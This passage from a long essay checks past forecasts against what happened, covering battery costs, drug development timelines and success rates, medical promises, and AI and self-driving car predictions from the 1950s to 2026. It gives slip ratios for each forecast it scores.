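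|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2010 | $360 | 2020 | 2015 | 0.5 |
| McKinsey, 2012 | $200 | 2020 | 2018 | 0.75 |
| McKinsey, 2012 | $160 | 2025 | 2019 | 0.5 |

Boston Consulting Group thought battery prices were unlikely to fall to $250 per kilowatt-hour by 2020 without a breakthrough in chemistry. The average price fell below that in 2017, and the cells were still lithium-ion.

Cost forecasts were wrong partly because they misjudged current costs. *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles* (Nykvist and Nilsson, 2015) collected more than 80 cost estimates published since 2007. It put the industry's average cost in 2014 at about $410 per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $300 for the leading manufacturers. A forecast that started from the average was therefore already several years behind the leading manufacturers.

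Analysts also had to predict how fast production would grow. A common model, Wright's law, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, estimated a learning rate of about 20% for lithium-ion cells, meaning that the price falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. A starting price of $1,000 would fall to $328 after five doublings and $107 after ten. A forecaster who knew the learning rate but expected five doublings when ten occurred would have predicted about three times the actual price.

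Extending the past price trend would have worked well in 2010 but less well in 2020. At least one later forecast was too optimistic. In December 2020, after a decade of steep falls, BloombergNEF expected an average battery pack price of $101 per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Lithium and other materials then became more expensive, and in 2022 the average rose for the first time in the survey's history. It was $139 in 2023, or about $118 in 2020 money. Adjusted for inflation, the average fell below the forecast level in 2024, a year late, which gives a slip ratio of 1.3.

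### Experts against trend models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a more systematic test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took experts' existing cost forecasts for six energy technologies and made their own with simple models, using only data from before each forecast's starting year. Some models followed Wright's law, and others assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Each forecast had a central figure and a range, and Meng and colleagues compared both with actual costs in 2019.

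The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central figures were closer to it. The Tauri Group also found that extending a trend predicts the timing of events better than expert opinion does, but this comparison is fairer because the experts and the models were forecasting the same thing.

Even so, the experts and the models both expected too little progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes sped up the whole energy sector in ways that past data could not show. The test also covered only six technologies and one end year, and the same chance events could have affected all six. The models can be run only on technologies with a price history, so the test leaves out any that never reached the market. It supports using trends for existing products, but it can't show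 that trends would help predict when solid-state batteries will launch.

### Why launches ran late and prices fell early

The launch dates came from companies describing their own work, often while raising money, so both the planning fallacy and the incentive to promise early would make the dates too early. The consultants who forecast pack prices were not predicting their own work, which can explain why they were less optimistic than the developers, but not why they were too pessimistic.

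To launch a solid-state battery, a company needs one design to pass every test, and a single weak point, such as cracking after a few hundred charges, can stop it. The average battery price, by contrast, can fall through many small improvements at many companies, and when one idea fails, buyers switch to a manufacturer whose idea worked. A forecaster who looks at one company's problems will therefore tend to underestimate the whole industry's progress.

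Differences in manufacturing experience widen the gap. By 2010 companies had been making lithium-ion batteries for nearly 20 years, and they could copy and improve on existing factories when they built new ones. QuantumScape had to develop its own process for making the separator and then automate it. In 2026, six years after the company scheduled mass production, its chief executive told investors that moving a unique technology to a highly automated line was "a significant challenge".

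QuantumScape was late because it could not yet make its solid-state cells in quantity. Falling lithium-ion prices could have contributed by making the new batteries harder to sell, but they explain little of the delay. The company's 2020 plan already assumed that prices would fall by 5% a year, and average pack prices fell by slightly less than that between 2020 and 2025. Until someone makes solid-state batteries in quantity, there will be no price trend from which to forecast their cost.

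## Drugs: cohort studies, trial registries and public promises

Battery developers mostly ran late and a few gave up, but drug developers give up on most of the drugs they test in people. The chance that a drug never arrives therefore usually matters more than the likely delay. Medicine has better records than fusion or batteries because developers must test drugs in a fixed order and enter their planned dates in public registries. Researchers have also followed whole groups of discoveries for 20 years, rather than picking famous cases.

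### From the laboratory to approval

A new drug usually starts with a laboratory finding, such as a protein that drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the protein and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people then run in three phases. In Phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The developer then applies for approval, and the regulator usually decides within about a year.

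Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated success rates from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each drug separately for each disease. The last column below is the product of the success rates for all remaining stages.

| Stage | Share that pass | Chance of approval at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 14.1% |
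| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 91.8% |

A company that gives an approval date as it starts Phase 3 therefore has about an even chance of winning approval, however good its schedule is. At the start of Phase 1, the chance is one in 15, and it varies by disease, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs and 4.7% for cancer drugs to 19.1% for blood disorder drugs.

The overall success rate was 10.4% in a 2014 analysis and has fallen in each update since, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit as early as Phase 1 and drop weak drugs sooner. The Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. But success rates in Phases 2 and 3 also fell, which dropping weak drugs earlier should have prevented.

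Clinical development took an average of 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive at the trials company IQVIA. Much of that time is spent finding patients and waiting between trials. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

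Readers can use these figures to quickly check any medical promise. A treatment that has not yet been given to a person is typically at least ten years from approval, even if every trial succeeds. Some drugs for rare or deadly diseases are approved faster, but a researcher who promises a treatment in five years based on a mouse experiment is usually leaving most of the trials out of the estimate.

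### What became of promising discoveries

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading basic-science journals. They found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and checked what had come of those promises by October 2002.

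| Outcome after about 20 years | Findings (out of 101) |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| Used widely | 1 |

The researchers chose the articles before checking the outcomes, so the 5% is a real success rate. They did not collect target dates, so slip ratios can't be calculated. But if all 101 teams had predicted a licensed treatment within 20 years, about 96 would have been wrong.

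A few of the other 96 findings might still lead to something, but the odds are poor, because findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. Findings moved into human trials about eight times as fast if one of the article's authors worked in industry, though the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 19). Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects already closest to a product.

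One reason for the failures may be that researchers choose poorly among the candidates. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human trials had worked no better in animals than the rest.

Newspaper stories did no better than journal articles. Bailey and Balls (2020), in *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, identified 27 medical "breakthroughs" from animal research reported in British national newspapers in 1995. Twenty-five years later, they counted one success (an injectable filler for broken bones), three partial successes, three unclear cases and 20 failures. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments. The scoring was strict, since an approved treatment could count as only a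 partial success if other evidence suggested the animal work had not been crucial. Bailey and Balls also cite an earlier review of 76 highly cited animal studies, eight of which led to approved treatments.

Some of the 20 failures were only late. Bailey and Balls counted drugs against *ras* cancer genes as a failure because regulators had not approved any. In May 2021, seven months after their paper came out, the US approved sotorasib, which blocks a mutated *ras* protein in some lung cancers. India authorised the first DNA vaccine for people that August, and in January 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted the heart of a genetically modified pig into a patient, who lived for two more months. None of these fulfils everything the newspapers promised in 1995. One of the articles had said that the first transplants from pigs would probably begin the following year. If the Maryland operation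 counts, that claim has a slip ratio of about 20.

### How long the successes took

In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues traced 32 treatments back to their first descriptions. Each treatment had been the subject of a study that claimed a benefit, appeared between 1990 and 2004 and gathered at least 1,000 citations. The median time from first description to highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half took between 14 and 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

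We can't treat 24 years as a normal development time. Treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted had taken a median of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Many of the contradicted treatments were old substances, such as vitamin E, that had been available for decades before anyone claimed they greatly improved survival. Much of the delay was time in which nobody was trying to develop that use. The 2008 blog post *The Long and Winding Road(map)* pointed out that the sample also leaves out bone-marrow transplants, antibodies against cancer and other important advances, because counting citations favours common diseases. All 32 treatments had become prominent, like the 13 innovations that Gross and colleagues timed.

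Other estimates differ mainly because they use different start and end points. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of such studies, includes one in which drugs took 11 to 67 years, and 28 on average, to get from the enabling research to the market. Another study measured only the time from the publication of a trial of a heart-attack treatment to a guideline recommending it, which was 6 to 13 years. The popular figure of 17 years comes from adding up the results of several studies.

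### Stem cells in the newspapers

Kalina Kamenova and Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta studied when newspapers said stem-cell treatments would arrive, using 307 articles published between 2010 and 2013 in 14 British, American and Canadian newspapers. According to EuroStemCell's *Ethics to Hype*, a summary that Caulfield reviewed, 212 of the articles (69%) said treatments would arrive within five to ten years or sooner.

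Even the latest of those dates passed in 2023. Kamenova and Caulfield did not check each prediction, but most must have been wrong. Europe approved a stem-cell treatment for burned eyes in 2015, but few stem-cell therapies have reached routine use, as *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* noted in 2025. We should have expected this from the drug industry's averages. If each of the 212 articles had been about a different treatment just starting Phase 1, about 14 treatments would eventually have won approval, and half of those might have taken more than ten years.

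Scientists, not journalists, were the main source of the early dates. They supplied the date in 64% of the 212 articles, which fits Tichy's finding about over-optimistic experts.

In November 2011 the Californian company Geron ended the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, for spinal injuries. Most articles remained optimistic after this major setback, although more of them included warnings and some moved the expected date from "10 years or less" to the "distant future".

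### Planned and actual trial dates

Newspaper articles rarely define their milestones, but trial registries are more specific. When researchers register a trial, they enter a planned completion date and number of participants. The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can compare the first plan with the result.

*Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* compared the planned end dates and recruitment of randomised trials in surgery with what happened. The researchers included only trials whose original end date had passed, and they counted any still running as delayed so that slow trials could not drop out of the results. To count as fully successful, a trial had to finish within its planned time and recruit as many participants as planned.

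The second requirement matters because a trial can meet its date by stopping with too few patients to answer the question. *Work smart, not hard* looked at 92 completed, registered trials of spinal fusion (surgery that joins vertebrae). Only 12 reached their planned number of participants, and some fell short by as much as 90%. These were not drug trials, and surgeons may find it harder to recruit patients than drug companies. But in any field, someone who checked only the dates would miss the shortfall, just as the slip ratio doesn't reflect how small QuantumScape's first factory line will be.

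### An HIV vaccine, a cure for diabetes and the 2025 Alzheimer's goal

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years". This became the best-known failed promise in medicine, though it is usually misquoted as a promise of a vaccine within two years. The first US trial opened in 1987, giving a slip ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) of about 1.7. Many battery companies have ratios at least that high.

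People thought Heckler had forecast a usable vaccine, which still does not exist after 42 years. Scored against that milestone, the ratio would be at least 21. In the most successful large trial, run in Thailand and reported in 2009, the vaccine cut infections by about 31%, too little for a licence. Heckler had forecast a step that researchers knew how to take. Making a vaccine that worked was much harder because almost nobody's immune system clears HIV unaided, which left researchers with no natural cure to copy.

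Many people with type 1 diabetes remember a doctor telling them at diagnosis that a cure was five years away. The promise can't be traced to any one person, and it has become a joke like the one about fusion. For someone who heard it in 1986, the slip ratio is at least 8. Real advances have helped the promise persist. In 2000 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported that seven patients no longer needed insulin injections after receiving insulin-producing cells from donors. But five years after such transplants, only about 10% of the team's patients still didn't need injections.

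In 2025 the company Vertex reported better results with cells grown from stem cells. A year after a full dose, 10 of 12 patients needed no insulin. The patients have to take drugs that suppress their immune systems, so people may disagree about whether this is a cure.

Governments have set two different goals for Alzheimer's disease, both with a 2025 deadline. The first US national plan, in May 2012, aimed to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease. At a London summit in December 2013, the G8 countries aimed to find a cure or a "disease-modifying therapy". In July 2023 the US fully approved lecanemab, which slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months compared with a placebo. That arguably meets the G8 goal early, with a slip ratio of 0.8, although critics doubt that patients notice the difference. Nobody can yet prevent Alzheimer's, so the slip ratio for the US goal is at least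 1.1 and still rising.

US government spending on Alzheimer's research rose from less than $500 million a year in 2011 to more than $3 billion, so lack of money explains this miss less easily than it might explain fusion's. Both dates were also goals meant to rally support, and neither government said how likely it thought success was.

### COVID-19 vaccines came early

*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 28 vaccine specialists from late June and early July 2020. The specialists had a median of 25 years' experience, and most worked at Canadian universities. For each of three milestones, they gave their best guess, the soonest plausible date and the latest plausible date. The table shows their median answers, as reported in *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020). The outcomes are for the United States, and the slip ratio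 is calculated from the best guess.

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 | 0.5 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | February 2021 | March–April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 | 0.6 |
| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September–October 2021 | July 2022 | 19 April 2021 | 0.6 |

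All three events happened before the earliest date the experts gave, so the experts erred in the opposite direction from the thesis students who missed their own worst-case dates. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit, and that trial found the vaccine more than 90% effective.

Professional forecasters had been even more pessimistic. On 18 May 2020 Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament, gave a 51% chance that no vaccine would be widely available before April 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Covid 19 vaccine is a long way off forecasters say* (2020). Its forecasters became much more optimistic within a week.

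Ordinary people did about as well as the experts. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans and Canadians in a follow-up paper, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*. Their median dates for a public vaccine were August and September 2021, slightly closer to the actual date than the experts'. About 38% expected a vaccine before the experts' soonest date. They were right, but their accuracy shows little skill because some of them thought a vaccine was already available.

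The experts had good reasons for caution. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. But that record came from developers who took one step at a time, because each step costs more than the last and they did not want to pay for the next until the previous one had worked. In 2020 governments took over much of that financial risk, and the developers overlapped the steps:

- Moderna began Phase 3 in July 2020, while its Phase 2 trial was still running. Pfizer and BioNTech ran all three phases as parts of one continuous trial.
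- Companies made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have thrown them away if the trials had failed.
- Regulators examined the data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete application. The US then allowed emergency use after about two months of safety data from half the participants, and gave full approval later.

The trials were large. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants, and it finished quickly because volunteers were plentiful and the virus was spreading so fast that enough people in the placebo group soon fell ill to compare with the vaccinated group. The developers also started with years of research on related coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines, which let Moderna inject its first volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

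More money and overlapping trials remove waiting time from vaccine development, but researchers still need a design that works. Nobody had one for HIV, so these methods would not have produced a vaccine by 1990. Even for COVID-19, production fell behind schedule. The US programme had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, and had distributed about 50 million by the end of that month.

### Drugs designed with AI

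Companies that design drugs with AI hope to find better molecules and find them faster. The dates they have given so far are more often for the start of trials than for approval.

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Google's parent Alphabet created in 2021, grew out of DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes. In January 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he changed the date to the end of 2026. Both dates were about 11 months away when he gave them, so the drift rate was 0. If the first trial started at the very end of 2026, the original claim would have a slip ratio of about 2, although a one-year delay is small by the standards of drug development.

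Insilico Medicine has got further. It used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on that protein. Going from the target to a molecule ready for the last laboratory tests took about 18 months, a process that often takes several years. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. Insilico announced that it had dosed the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well.

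Phase 1 began in early 2022, so approval in late 2029 or 2030 would mean about eight years of clinical development. That is somewhat faster than the industry's recent average of nine to ten years, but the big time saving came before the trials. The forecast also applies only "if things go well". At the industry's average rates, a drug starting Phase 3 has about a 50% chance of approval, so the chance of a new drug by 2030 is roughly even, and lower if Phase 3 runs late. Rentosertib's good Phase 2 result might justify better odds, but many drugs that fail in Phase 3 also had good Phase 2 results.

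AI may also raise the chance of success. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of recent AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1, far more than comparable programmes without AI. They did no better than others in Phase 2, and too few have finished Phase 3 to judge. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an earlier analysis that found the same pattern, with success rates of 80–90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. The review attributes this to AI being good at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, which is mostly what Phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule will fail if the theory of the disease is wrong.

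Sceptics think even the Phase 1 advantage may come from easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If the advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay at the industry average, raising Phase 1 success from 47.3% to 75% would lift the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be very valuable to a drug company, but about nine in ten drugs entering trials would still fail.

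Hassabis's boldest medical forecast is much harder to reconcile with these numbers. He told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". A drug that entered Phase 1 on the day of the interview would win approval in about 2035 if it took as long as the 2025 average. For the forecast to come true, either almost every cure must already have been in trials by then, or trials must become much shorter. Far more capable AI, which Hassabis expects well before 2035, could speed up the design of drugs and perhaps predict which ones will fail, but it would have more trouble shortening trials for diseases that progress slowly. The lecanemab trial followed each patient for 18 months to detect a modest slowing of Alzheimer's, and a trial of a drug to prevent the disease would have to run until healthy participants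 fell ill.

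## AI predictions from the 1950s to 2018 and what became of them

Hassabis's forecast about disease assumes that much more capable AI will arrive soon, and researchers have been giving dates for its arrival since the 1950s. The best-known early dates came from a few founders of the field. Later writers often repeated them without context, so judging them fairly has to start from the original wording.

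### The founders' dates

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave operations researchers a talk he had prepared with Allen Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

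The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, giving a slip ratio of 3.9. By then computers were vastly more powerful, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out. Many early AI researchers had believed that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

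The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. Counting that proof would also give a ratio of 3.9. If it is too minor to count, the ratio would be higher. The music prediction has no clear date, because Simon said in the same talk that "a competent judge" already found one computer's music aesthetically interesting. Psychologists still don't write most of their theories as programs.

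In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Three longer forecasts from the same period have fared as follows.

| Claim | Milestone | Target date | Slip ratio in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 | at least 3.3 |
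| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines and science takes off | 1978 | at least 4 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | about 1997 | about 2, or more |

People usually date Simon's claim to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, found it in a text from 1960. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. Simon did still predict machines technically able to do any job, and nobody has built them.

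Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. The target date in the table is based on a generation of 30 years. With AI now proving major theorems, someone could reasonably argue that his prediction came true in 2026. Minsky's ratio is lower than Simon's in large part because his wording was looser.

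Good, a British mathematician, gave several dates, so his drift rate can be calculated. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994 for a machine far more intelligent than any person. His stated horizon grew from 16 years to 24 in eight years, a drift rate of +1, the same as in Turchi's recollection of fusion. The two guesses were for slightly different milestones, but he seems to have meant the same kind of machine.

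The most extreme quotation from this period is probably unreliable. Darrach (1970), in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". That prediction would now have a ratio of at least 7. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as fit to explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. It is safer to leave the quotation out of any score.

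### How many researchers agreed?

Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that Simon and Minsky did not persuade most people to share it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the first two groups were too early, but the largest group has not yet been proved wrong.

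Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as that computer. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, replied to another of Minsky's bets by asking, "Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer critique in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges it largely correct.

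Most early AI papers gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to publish their views, in which case the published dates would make the field look more optimistic than it was. The failures also made researchers more careful. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, although companies invested heavily in AI during the 1980s. The boom was mostly in "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on a narrow task.

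### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to analyse these dates together. Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected, 95 of which gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When people gave dates only for slightly weaker or much stronger AI, he used those dates without adjusting them.

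Interpreting the predictions required some guesswork. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the second could be read as a range with a midpoint of 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

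They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, perhaps because they hope it will save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

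Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", a label for how someone had arrived at a date. An expert who used a model instead of intuition therefore counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Good and Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

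Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by their actual work:

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Some of the groups are very small, but people trying to build general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, much as the self-rated top experts did in Tichy's Delphi survey. The predictions still cluster after the correction, but much less so among ordinary AI researchers.

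AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different problem with the comparison to failed predictions. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 if it allowed ten years, but not if it allowed 40. A list of failed predictions therefore contains mostly short horizons, whatever forecasters believed, so comparing it with the full list reveals little about whether recent forecasts are any good.

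AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person, which left 65 entries. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, so the typical predicted date moved later as time passed. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all gave less than the median of 30 years. Even the cleaned list is not very diverse. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the entries came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who chose to make public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys.

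The clustering looks less damning in 2026 than it did in 2012. The median predicted date in Armstrong's reading was 2030, both before and after the cleaning, so at least half of the predictions are not yet due. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a prediction of "20 years" made in 2010 will have been exactly right, while the same prediction made in 1965 will have a slip ratio of 3.25. If it arrives in 2050, the 2010 prediction will have a slip ratio of 2.

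A forecaster can reasonably give the same horizon every time if they think AI needs a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished "grind", which is progress through steady work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that AI needed no new ideas.

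### Radiologists

By the 2010s, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples, was improving quickly, and researchers began to give much shorter timelines for AI to do particular jobs. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, then added that it might take ten.

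Both dates have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. If Hinton meant that software would replace radiologists, the slip ratio is at least 2 for his first date and has just passed 1 for his second. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The newspaper reported that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely in radiology, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

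Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients. Hinton's error mattered because he also said people should stop training radiologists. Training in the US takes about five years after medical school, so hospitals that had followed his advice in 2016 would have run short of new radiologists around 2021, the first date he gave.

### Driverless cars

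Robotaxis, which engineers class as level 4, carry passengers within areas that their operator has chosen and mapped. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, on any road and in any weather a human driver could handle. Developers in the 2010s often talked as if level 4 would quickly lead to level 5, and the accuracy of their predictions depends heavily on which level they had promised.

| Claim | Target date | Outcome | Slip ratio |
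|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012: self-driving cars for "ordinary people" | September 2017 | Robotaxis open to the public near Phoenix in October 2020; no car that drives itself anywhere | 1.6 for a robotaxi, at least 2.8 for a car that drives anywhere |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, January 2016: an owner in Los Angeles can summon an empty car from New York | about January 2018 | Not available | at least 5.4 |
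| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | none |

Brin's company did build a working service, now called Waymo. It was running in five US cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten during 2026. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that he expected Waymo to succeed, although it had pulled its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox ran smaller services in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following them.

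Even Waymo's cars rely on human help. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that answers came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. The companies don't publish how often their cars send requests for remote help. The need for staff affects the predicted dates because a service that needs workers in every new city is more expensive and slower to expand than one that needs only cars.

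Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none of the 18 has come true, even late. He chose the predictions to illustrate hype, and he judges them strictly. A more lenient judge might count any that promised only a robotaxi service as having come true. Several of the companies retracted their target dates before those dates arrived.

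### A sceptic's record

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most are "no earlier than" claims, which are easier to get right. He expected driverless taxis to take at least ten years to reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities. Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027 to prove him wrong. He also gave 2028 as the earliest date for robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house, or that help elderly people wash and get out of bed. In mid-2026 he knew of no convincing demonstration of either.

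Brooks's clearest miss was on robotaxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024, less than halfway through that period, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". Brooks does not count this as an error because remote staff help the cars. But he accepts remote help when he scores his 50-city prediction, where it makes no difference to the result. If he also accepted it for San Francisco, that prediction would be wrong.

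He also graded himself generously on AI. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the idea behind it. He counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a hit. The timing was good and the key paper had appeared in 2017, but he himself describes these models as deep-learning networks with many more layers. He admits he had no idea that it would be language models.

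He may have judged another of his predictions too harshly. He had expected companies to deploy conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025. In January 2026 he marked that as too optimistic, on the grounds that language models could not form lasting memories. But ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025. Whether that fulfills his prediction depends on what he meant by "long-term context", which he had not defined.

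## AI surveys and forecasting tournaments checked against results

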